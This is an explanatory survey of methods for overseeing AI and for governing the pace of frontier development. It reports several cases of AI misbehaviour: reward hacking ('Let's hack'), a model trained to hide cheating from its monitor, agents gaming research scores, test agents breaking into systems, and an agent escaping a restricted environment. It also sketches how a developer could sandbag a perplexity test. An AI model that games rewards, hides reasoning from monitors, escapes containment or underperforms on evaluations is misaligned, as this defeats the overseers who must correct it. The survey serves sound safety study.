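Clearer explanations have had mixed results. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a technology company to judge answers from a web-browsing agent that used GPT-5. Half of the answers were wrong. A new display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant steps. People found errors faster with the display, but their accuracy was 77.1 percent with it and 72.9 percent without it, a difference of two answers out of 48. Their average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer was also higher with the display, at 4.8 compared with 3.6 on a seven-point scale. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when visual explanations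 were provided. However, the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI when it explained itself. These findings are compatible if explanations encourage people to accept advice, which helps when the advice is good.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend having reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's. Green also cites experiments in which requiring a first judgement improved people's decisions. But the dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' study wrote down their answers first and still gave up 15 of 23 correct ones when a source seemed to support the system's mistake. Reviewers who judge first have something to compare with the AI's answer, but they still have to work out which of the two is right. Mitchell and colleagues also note early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance, which may make companies reluctant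 to adopt them.

Employers can also measure a reviewer's catch rate by planting known errors in the AI's output. They otherwise cannot know this rate, because nobody has a list of the mistakes that got through. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted errors, the best estimate is 80 percent, and the true rate is probably between 67 and 89 percent. The estimate applies to real mistakes only if the planted ones are about as hard to find. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses too many should take a break, move to other work or retrain.

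The improvement in Dissanayake and colleagues' study is the closest thing to a test of whether planted errors also make people more careful. Learning that they had missed a defect led some participants to suspect a trap and check later tasks more thoroughly. Practice may explain part of the improvement, and the effect of seeing a failure may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed a correct task in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. If the effect does fade this quickly, an employer would have to plant errors often, and each one uses some of a reviewer's limited time.

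Another approach is to give the person and the AI different parts of the work. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis found better results in experiments that did this, but those experiments may have differed in other ways too. In software, another AI system can do part of the reviewing. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on bugs that people had found in real projects. The best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6 percent of the bugs that people had found before the code was merged. It also caught 64.2 percent of those that people had found only afterwards, which suggests that it could catch many mistakes that human reviewers miss. The benchmark contains only bugs that somebody eventually found, so it doesn't measure how well AI catches bugs that people never notice. The AI reviewer was also allowed up to five comments to identify each bug,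 and a programmer would still have to work out which comments were right.

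## How people could oversee AI more capable than themselves

People find it harder to judge whether an AI reviewer's comments are right when they could not have done the work under review themselves. Suppose an AI system writes a 100,000-line program that calculates drug doses for a hospital. An engineer who reads 200 lines an hour needs 500 hours to read it once, and may not know enough pharmacology to notice a wrong formula. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods meant to let people supervise AI on work they could not check unaided.

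### When checking is easier than doing

People can often check work they could not have done. Finding the two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to give 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm the answer, 83 and 97, with one multiplication. Similarly, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) points out that verifying a bug in a program is easier than finding one. If someone claims that a dosing program fails for babies under 3 kilograms, an engineer can enter a weight of 2.5 kilograms and compare the result with a reference table.

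A claim that the program has no faults is much harder to check, because no single test can confirm it. Several methods of scalable oversight therefore break the question of whether a whole piece of work is sound down into smaller questions about particular faults. This doesn't help if a particular fault is also hard to confirm, such as a drug's side effect that takes ten years to appear.

### Critique

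In critique, one model produces an answer, and the same model or another lists possible flaws in it. A human judge checks each point, then decides whether to accept the answer. For the dosing program, a useful critique would name the faulty function, a patient for whom it fails and the correct dose for that patient.

The 2022 work on self-critiquing models found that people noticed more flaws in answers when they had a model's critiques. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) applied the method to code with deliberately inserted bugs. ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model trained to write critiques, both caught substantially more of the bugs than experienced human contractors. Evaluators also preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80 percent of the time. That preference is weaker evidence than the bug count, because a convincing critique can be wrong, and AI critics sometimes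 report problems that don't exist.

A critic can also miss faults in work it could not have done itself. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) used AI judges to look for solutions to science problems that reached the right answer without the reasoning the problem was meant to test. For example, a model might find a number by bisection, repeatedly halving the range that contains it, when the problem called for mathematical analysis. Every step is correct, so a critic that looks only for wrong steps will find nothing. The judges tended to miss such cases on problems they could not have solved themselves. When a critic finds few flaws, then, the work may be good or the critic may not have understood it.

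To judge how well critics find flaws, researchers need to know where the flaws are. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) argues that they should test critics on solutions in which experts have identified the errors. Experts can't prepare such a test for work that none of them understand.

### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method called debate, in which two equally capable models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. Training rewards each model for winning, so each should learn to expose the other's errors.

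In theory, the judge has to check very little. Suppose one debater presents a calculation with 1,024 steps and the other disputes the result. The judge asks both what the result was after step 512. If they agree, the dispute is about the second half, and if they disagree, it is about the first. Ten such questions narrow the dispute to a single step, which the judge can check. More generally, according to *The Oversight Game* (2025), a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE if both sides play optimally. Polynomial time means the judge's work grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a similarly limited amount of memory, however long it takes.

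Real debaters do not argue perfectly, and an honest one may not be able to find the flaw in a long, tangled argument. Early experiments had mixed results, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a text that the judge could not see. The debates helped weaker judges, especially when the researchers had made the debaters more persuasive. But another 2024 study, led by Zachary Kenton, found that when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of the benefit in Khan's experiments probably came from debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked. The hospital's engineer has the whole program and needs help understanding it, which is closer to Kenton's case.

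Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps in that situation. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was right. For three of five pairings of models, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher than when the proposer argued unopposed, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. The other two pairings showed no benefit. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them, though five pairings are too few to establish a rule. A single critique provided nearly all the benefit, so the back-and-forth that distinguishes debate from critique added little.

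Carro and colleagues tested debate on 507 people in five experiments. The questions were about unfamiliar science and technology, and Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. After reading a debate, 57.6 percent of judges chose the right statement, up from 41.3 percent beforehand. Guessing would be right half the time, so a hospital could hardly rely on one such judge. Hearing one model argue for one answer did not help. Weighted voting by several judges raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. AI judges had less consistent results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to about 79 percent, a drop that could be due to chance.

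Developers can also use debate during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to produce answers the judge would approve, and its reward kept rising while its answers got worse. The researchers then added a critic that was rewarded for persuading the judge that answers were wrong. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without it, and stayed near its peak for much longer. The stability matters more than the extra two points, because developers without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has started to fall.

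The researchers also had to limit critiques to 150 words, because in early runs the critic won almost every round by writing at length, which the judge favoured. Such a limit may leave too little room to explain a subtle error. The critic was told to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward for undermining them, and by late in training it rarely accepted that a solution was correct. Mathematics also suits debate because every answer is definitely right or wrong. Kenton and colleagues warn that where no such answer exists, a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasive nonsense.

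### Weak-to-strong training

Critique and debate try to improve the judge's verdict. Weak-to-strong training accepts that the supervisor will make mistakes and relies on a stronger model to learn something better than it was taught. Collin Burns and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes how researchers test it. They train a small model on correct answers to make a weak supervisor. They then train a large model on the supervisor's answers, mistakes included. For comparison, they train another copy of the large model on correct answers, which gives the strong ceiling. The result is the share of the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

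$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the weak supervisor is right 60 percent of the time, the strong ceiling is 80 percent and the trained student reaches 75 percent, the student has recovered (75 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 75 percent, of the gap. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0. Kenton and colleagues used a similar measure for debate. Training with an answer key reached 77.3 percent, 4.7 points above ordinary AI feedback. Debate recovered 2.1 of those points, or about 45 percent of the gap.

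A student model can surpass its supervisor if pretraining has already given it most of the ability it needs, so the supervisor's answers mainly show it which task to do. It also helps if the supervisor's mistakes are irregular. A bright pupil whose teacher makes occasional arithmetic mistakes may still work out the right rule, but is likely to copy a mistake the teacher makes every time.

In Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a model with 0.5 billion weights to supervise one with 4 billion in predicting which of two chat replies people prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23 percent of the gap. A team of nine Claude agents then recovered 97 percent in five days, for about $18,000. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it gained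 only half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. The agents had also found ways to raise their scores that none of the researchers had predicted, so a test on entirely new data is better evidence than the 97 percent.

The method can fail when the supervisor sees unfamiliar material. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the student did worse than its weak supervisor on 11 of 19 kinds of distorted image. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) tested a related method and found larger improvements when the two models were closer in size. This is discouraging because the method is meant for cases where the gap between them is very large. Calculating the PGR also requires correct answers, which nobody would have for work beyond any expert's ability, so developers could not tell how much of the performance gap they had recovered.

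### Machine-checked proof

In some fields, a person can accept a result without judging the argument for it. The author of a machine-checked proof, whether human or AI, writes every step in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A person has to trust only the checker and the statement proved. The proof can run to a million lines and come from a system that nobody trusts, because the checker rejects any wrong step. Mathematicians could therefore accept a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis before they understood it. The core of a checker can be small enough for experts to examine closely, and they can use the same checker for many proofs.

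It is easier to make a mistake in the statement being proved. Suppose an engineer asks for proof that a program sorts lists correctly, and defines correct sorting as producing a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies that definition. The statement must also require the output to contain exactly the same items as the input. An AI system could produce a valid proof using the first definition, and only a person who thought about what sorting is for would notice the problem.

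The dosing program's developers could prove that it never exceeds the maximum dose in a table, but this would not show that the table is right or that nurses will enter weights in kilograms rather than pounds. Nobody has formally defined what is good for a patient. Machine-checked proof gives more certainty than the other methods, but only about properties that someone can define exactly.

### Reading a model's reasoning

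Proof is rarely possible for an agent that browses the web or runs a company's computers. But many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A monitor, usually another AI model, can read this text and flag signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) reports that models that exploited a flaw in their training have written phrases as plain as "Let's hack".

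Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model's written reasoning can be informative. The first is that models sometimes have to write their reasoning down. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which process each word through a fixed number of layers. A long series of dependent steps does not fit into one pass, so the model has to use the written text as working memory. The second is that models may write out their reasoning on easier tasks because they tend to, even though they could manage without it. An innocent-looking record is weak evidence of safety on those tasks, because the model could have done harmful reasoning internally. Even on hard tasks, the text may leave something out.

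OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured how much monitors can learn from reasoning, using 13 evaluations. In one type, researchers change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and test whether a monitor can tell that this affected the model's answer. Others test whether the monitor can identify the method the model used, or predict whether its code cheats. One of OpenAI's scores, written G-mean², multiplies two rates:

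$$\text{G-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real cases the monitor catches. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of harmless cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80 percent of cheating and clears 95 percent of honest work scores 0.76. One that flags everything catches all the cheating but scores 0, because it clears nothing.

Monitors that read the reasoning did much better in almost every setting than those that were given only actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were also easier to monitor. A developer could therefore replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model would need more computing and might be slightly less capable. OpenAI calls these drawbacks a "monitorability tax".

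People may not always be able to monitor models by reading their reasoning. Korbak and colleagues warned that models could drift away from readable language as developers use more reinforcement learning, or learn to write reasoning that looks good if developers reward them for that. New designs might also let models reason at length without words. At first the measurements were reassuring. In December 2025 OpenAI found that two large reinforcement learning runs had not made its models materially harder to monitor, and in March 2026 it still described models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor.

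By November OpenAI was more pessimistic. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) used two indirect measures: how much a model can do without written reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes. Better text prediction and some design changes increased the first, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase the second. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported findings from its pre-release testing of models in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). It wrote that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

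*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity, meaning those that predict text better, can do more without writing their reasoning down. Ordinary progress in pretraining may therefore weaken chain-of-thought monitoring even if developers never interfere with the reasoning. It also makes it harder for developers to establish that a model cannot cause a catastrophe without its written reasoning, which is a condition in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025).

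Developers may be able to restore some of what they lose. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that rewards reasoning that makes a model's output easier to predict. For each question, the researchers sampled several attempts and compared an output's probability given its own reasoning with its average probability given the reasoning from all the attempts. If these probabilities were 80 and 25 percent, the reasoning would be informative, but if they were equal, it would reveal nothing specific about that output.

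They tried this on a model whose reasoning had become less complete after it was trained to reason more briefly. Its monitorability rating on a set of science questions had dropped from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56 percent of that loss and kept 80 percent of the reduction in length, but on mathematics problems it recovered only 24 percent of the loss. In a separate test, a monitor had caught 1.4 percent of the cases in which a model cheated in its code, because earlier training had taught the model to conceal its cheating. After the new training, the monitor caught 37.4 percent, which still left most of the cheating undetected.

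### How success falls as the gap grows

All these methods depend on how far the system is ahead of its overseer. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models of different abilities play four games. In each, a guard tries to catch or stop an opponent that tries to get past it. The researchers rated the players with the Elo system from chess, in which the guard's chance of winning is

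$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

Here $E_G$ is the guard's rating and $E_H$ the opponent's. Equal ratings give each side a 50 percent chance of winning, and a guard 400 points behind has about a 9 percent chance. Skill at a particular game does not always rise at the same rate as general ability, so Engels and colleagues fitted separate lines for guards and opponents in each game. They then estimated the chance of successful oversight when the system is 400 points ahead in general ability.

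| Game | The guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7 percent success rate is far higher than the others, but it is barely better than guessing, because a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. Success rates generally fell further as the gap widened.

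The estimates already account for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one. Splitting a large gap in ability this way can make each step easier, but every step has to succeed. If each of three steps has a 90 percent chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is 73 percent. If the model being overseen has the advantage even at equal ability, a single step appears to work best.

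These figures don't predict how real systems would perform, because the games were simple, the models are now old, and the researchers told the models to deceive instead of studying deception that arose in training. The differences between the games are more useful. In Debate, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters gained no advantage. In Backdoor Code, opponents improved faster than guards. Developers would do well to look for forms of oversight like Debate, where extra intelligence mostly helps the overseer.

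Engels and colleagues also point out that repeated risks add up if a single failure is permanent. If each round has a 1 percent chance of failure, the chance of getting through 69 rounds without one is about half. Developers who trained a new system every month would reach 69 rounds in less than six years.

### Who monitors the monitors

The UK AI Security Institute says in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that using one frontier AI agent to monitor another is now typical. The institute's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that a monitor can respond to worrying behaviour by triggering automatic safeguards or asking for human review. People then see only what the monitor passes on, so they need some reason to trust the monitor.

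OpenAI found that more capable models generally make better monitors. But a monitor as capable as the agent raises the same doubts about its goals as the agent does. A weaker model that people have had longer to study may be easier to trust, though it will miss more. Letting it read the agent's reasoning partly makes up for this. When OpenAI gave monitors more time to think, their results improved faster if they could read the agent's reasoning than if they saw only its actions. A weak monitor will therefore become less useful if agents' written reasoning becomes less informative.

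Adding more monitors helps only if they make different mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested every possible three-member jury from a group of five AI judges. The best judge scored 89.55 percent alone, and the best jury scored only 89.61 percent, because the top judges mostly got the same cases wrong. If three judges were each right 89.55 percent of the time and erred independently, their majority vote would be right about 97 percent of the time. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines whether different safety methods also fail in the same ways. A developer who uses critique, debate and monitoring has less protection than it seems if one weakness, such as a blind spot common to all current models, would defeat all three.

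People can test a monitor by planting faults they already know about, just as employers can test a reviewer. This takes much less skill than finding unknown faults, and a few people can do it for a monitor that reads millions of actions. People also have to decide what counts as a fault, how many false alarms to accept and who can stop the system when an alarm is real.

Wen and colleagues expect research to shift in this direction, with the main difficulty becoming designing good tests rather than inventing methods to pass them. They could still understand their agents' ideas, and verifying those ideas took them far less time than coming up with them would have. But they expect that if developers reward only results, agents will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify. People might then know that a method scored well without knowing why it worked or when it would stop working.

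That would also weaken accountability, which Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* is at risk when nobody can monitor what an AI system does. If the dosing program harmed a patient, the hospital could show that every AI reviewer had approved it. The family could reasonably ask why the hospital trusted those reviewers, and someone at the hospital would need a better reason than another AI system's recommendation.

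## Who controls the pace and direction of AI development

A hospital can refuse to buy an AI system, but it has no say in how the developer trained it or whether the developer will build a more powerful one. People at AI companies make those decisions, with more and more help from AI. This work needs oversight long before a product goes on sale, because AI can do damage while it is still being tested. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems and compromised some of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

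### How AI helps to build AI

A researcher might think a model would reason better if its training data included more worked proofs. Somebody has to collect the proofs, write the code, start a training run, watch it for failures, and compare the results with the old model's. Agents can now do much of this. If an agent also suggests the next experiment, the researcher may do little more than read a summary and approve the plan. In full recursive self-improvement, AI systems would design and train their successors without people, and each generation would be better at building the next. If one of these systems had a hidden fault and wrote its successor's training data and tests, the successor could inherit the fault and still pass the tests.

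In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays, or 24.8 hours, for every human workday. A researcher who did nothing but watch could follow less than a third of that work as it happened. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this figure measures running time, not discoveries. Hours an agent spends on a bad idea count as much as hours spent on a good one.

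OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reports that in October agents completed without help an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of agent computing a day.

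The rise from 23 to 46 percent probably reflects better agents, but researchers choose which tasks to give them. If researchers got better at choosing tasks that agents do well, the rate would rise even if the agents stayed the same. If they moved on to harder tasks, the increase would understate how much the agents had improved.

Automation can make the remaining human work look like an obstacle. A formula from computer engineering, known as Amdahl's law, shows why:

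$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}$$

Here $f$ is the share of a project that agents take over, and $k$ is how many times faster they do it. Suppose a project takes people 100 hours, and agents take over 60 of those hours and work ten times as fast. The project now takes 40 + 6 = 46 hours, which is about 2.2 times faster. Even infinitely fast agents could not make it more than 2.5 times faster. The 40 hours that people still work have gone from 40 percent of the project's time to 87 percent, so a company in a hurry has most to gain by cutting the human part, including the checks.

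OpenAI found that in the first half of 2026, people still intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. The company says people still choose its research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. But people who make the final decision can still lose influence over it if agents ran the experiments, selected the results and wrote the summary.

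### Thresholds and safeguards

One way to keep people in control of development is to decide in advance when it must stop. Under a threshold rule, a developer names a capability that would be too dangerous without certain safeguards, and tests each new model for it. If a model has the capability, the developer may continue only with those safeguards in place. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, describes one such test, in which one group of novices attempts a simulated version of a dangerous task with a model's help and another group attempts it without. The difference between the groups' results shows how much the model helps.

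These rules are also called if-then commitments. According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, they suit people with very different expectations about AI. Someone who doubts that models will ever become dangerous can accept a rule that applies only if they do. Sixteen companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

OpenAI applied a rule of this kind on August 7, 2026, when early evidence suggested that its Astra model might have "critical" hacking abilities. Researchers could then run Astra only in more secure environments. Over the following week, the computing used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, but the computing used for other models rose by 17.2 percent. This offset about 85 percent of the drop, so the total hardly changed. The rule served its purpose if the other models were less dangerous, but it barely slowed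 the company's research as a whole.

Threshold rules also depend on accurate tests. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the supporting software, so the choice of software would have decided whether a safety rule set at 80 percent took effect. Developers need a margin for progress between tests. If a dangerous skill improves by 5 points a month and a company tests for it every two months, the threshold should be at least 10 points below the level the company wants to avoid.

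### Altman and Brockman's proposal

Most threshold rules concern one danger at a time, such as hacking. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed a limit on general ability. According to Constantin, they argue for limits on how capable superintelligence can be relative to people, which can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. They would also require developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

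They suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the common yardstick. OpenAI's chief scientist had made the case for it a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argues that most modern AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from pretraining, so developers should track how well pretraining is going. Pachocki also published OpenAI's scores, even though they show competitors where the company stands.

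An exam stops being useful once models get nearly everything right, but perplexity can keep falling for much longer. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which the best score rose from 43.9 percent in 2020 to around 90 percent in 2025. Scores can't go much above 93 percent without cheating, because about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors. Perplexity also reflects improvements in training methods, which a limit on computing power would miss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commentator who prefers it to computing power for this reason.

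A more specific argument for using perplexity in the first threshold is that models that predict text better tend to be harder to monitor. A fall in perplexity is therefore a sign that monitoring may be getting harder, as well as a sign of progress.

But Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, called the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is a little unfair, because a limit that moves only when a developer proves something can still be strict. But no company has to do anything differently until someone sets the limit and chooses who will judge whether companies meet it.

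### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4, 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress a perplexity cap would still allow. Ivanov compared open reasoning models whose underlying pretrained models had the same perplexity. Newer ones were more capable because developers had improved the later stages of training. Their scores on an index of general ability rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a margin of error of 35 to 75 percent. If the best models gained 10 points a year, models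 under a perplexity cap would gain about 5. Ivanov doubts that the estimate would hold exactly for closed models or under a real cap. Progress under a real cap might be faster, since developers would put more effort into the stages it didn't cover.

Perplexity scores are also hard to compare. O'Shei (2026) explains in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that they vary with how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models each give the next word a probability of 1/16. The first treats the word as one token, so its perplexity is 16. The second splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, so its perplexity is 4. The second looks much better, although both predicted the word equally well. Companies could fix this by measuring loss per character instead of per token and using the same test text.

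Cheating is harder to prevent. Under a cap, a developer wants its model to look worse than it is. It could mix 10 percent random guessing into the model's predictions during the test, which would lower a correct word's probability from 50 to about 45 percent and raise the perplexity from 2 to 2.2, and then remove the guessing afterwards. An inspector with full access might notice this, but one who received only the scores would not.

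Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning may be the most serious of the three. A cap on perplexity could slow the part of training that teaches models about the world while encouraging reinforcement learning, which teaches them to pursue high scores and made o3 more inclined to please its grader.

### What a better yardstick would need

A better measure would cover the finished system, including its tools and every stage of training, because that is what can cause harm. Several tests would be harder to game than one. The *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, which Anthropic has used in its safety evaluations, combines many benchmarks into a single score. It estimates benchmark difficulty and model ability together, so evaluators can compare models tested on different benchmarks and add harder ones as models improve.

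An index of ability doesn't measure danger, because a weaker system might exceed its permissions while a very capable one stays within them. O'Shei proposes that evaluators test systems in isolated environments to see what tasks they can complete, whether they respect limits on their access, and how safely they behave.

If the first limit is meant to keep models monitorable, evaluators could also test directly how well monitoring works. They could plant misbehaviour and forbid the next step if the monitors caught less than an agreed share of it. This would be more informative than perplexity, though a model might misbehave in ways that nobody thought to plant. Someone other than the developer would have to run these tests during training, with enough access to detect a model that was deliberately underperforming.

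### Who could say stop

Even a perfect measure needs someone with the power to act on it.

| Who decides | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Knows the most and can act within hours | Loses money and time by stopping |
| An outside evaluator | Has less to gain from a release | Can only warn, unless a law or contract lets it do more |
| A court | Hears both sides and can enforce its order | Needs evidence of harm that may not have happened yet |
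| A national government | Can set rules for every company in the country | Fears falling behind other countries |
| A treaty organisation | Could restrain rival countries together | Takes years to set up and needs a way to catch cheating |

Companies have already paused work voluntarily. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks after the July incident, and in September it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a restricted environment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic has delayed training too. But outsiders learned of these decisions from the companies and can't tell how often a company considered pausing but carried on.

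Outside evaluators could help with that. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Part of the plan was for companies to host evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic has begun to do. An evaluator who sees training as it happens could notice a problem months before release. However, a company that hosts evaluators voluntarily can also end their access.

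A law could give their warnings more force. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the bill would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and it would have let the government block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

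To stop a release under the leaked bill, the government would have to prove that a catastrophe was imminent, while Altman and Brockman's proposal would require the company to show that its safeguards were adequate. Suppose experts put the chance that a new model would cause a catastrophe anywhere between 0 and 10 percent, and no test can narrow the range. The government could hardly prove its case, so the company could release the model under the bill. Under the proposal, the company probably couldn't show that its safeguards were adequate. Since the most advanced systems are also the hardest to evaluate, who has the burden of proof may matter more than which measure is used.

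The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wants federal law mainly to set a minimum standard that states can exceed in most areas, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

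The US government has so far relied on promises from AI companies. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, so a company that broke it would mainly risk its reputation.

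Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. Reuters later reported, in early November, that Trump didn't mind guardrails if they did not leave the United States far behind China. But two weeks after that, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

On November 30, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies including the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham has indicated that these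 principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter. But G20 agreements are normally statements of intent, so a compact of this kind would not by itself give anyone the power to halt a training run.

Some researchers think only a stronger international deal would be enough. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States' lead over China is shorter than that, so China would overtake it if it slowed down alone for that long. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, though he also supports talks with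 China.

The two disagree partly about how long it would take to make superintelligence safe. The American lead might be long enough if it takes one year, but if it takes ten, no country could take that long unless its rivals also slowed down.

### Competition and antitrust law

Companies face the same problem on a smaller scale. OpenAI said its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and argues that shared rules would keep careful companies from falling behind. Two companies might each prefer that both slow down, but neither wants to slow down alone. They could agree to slow down together, but that may be illegal.

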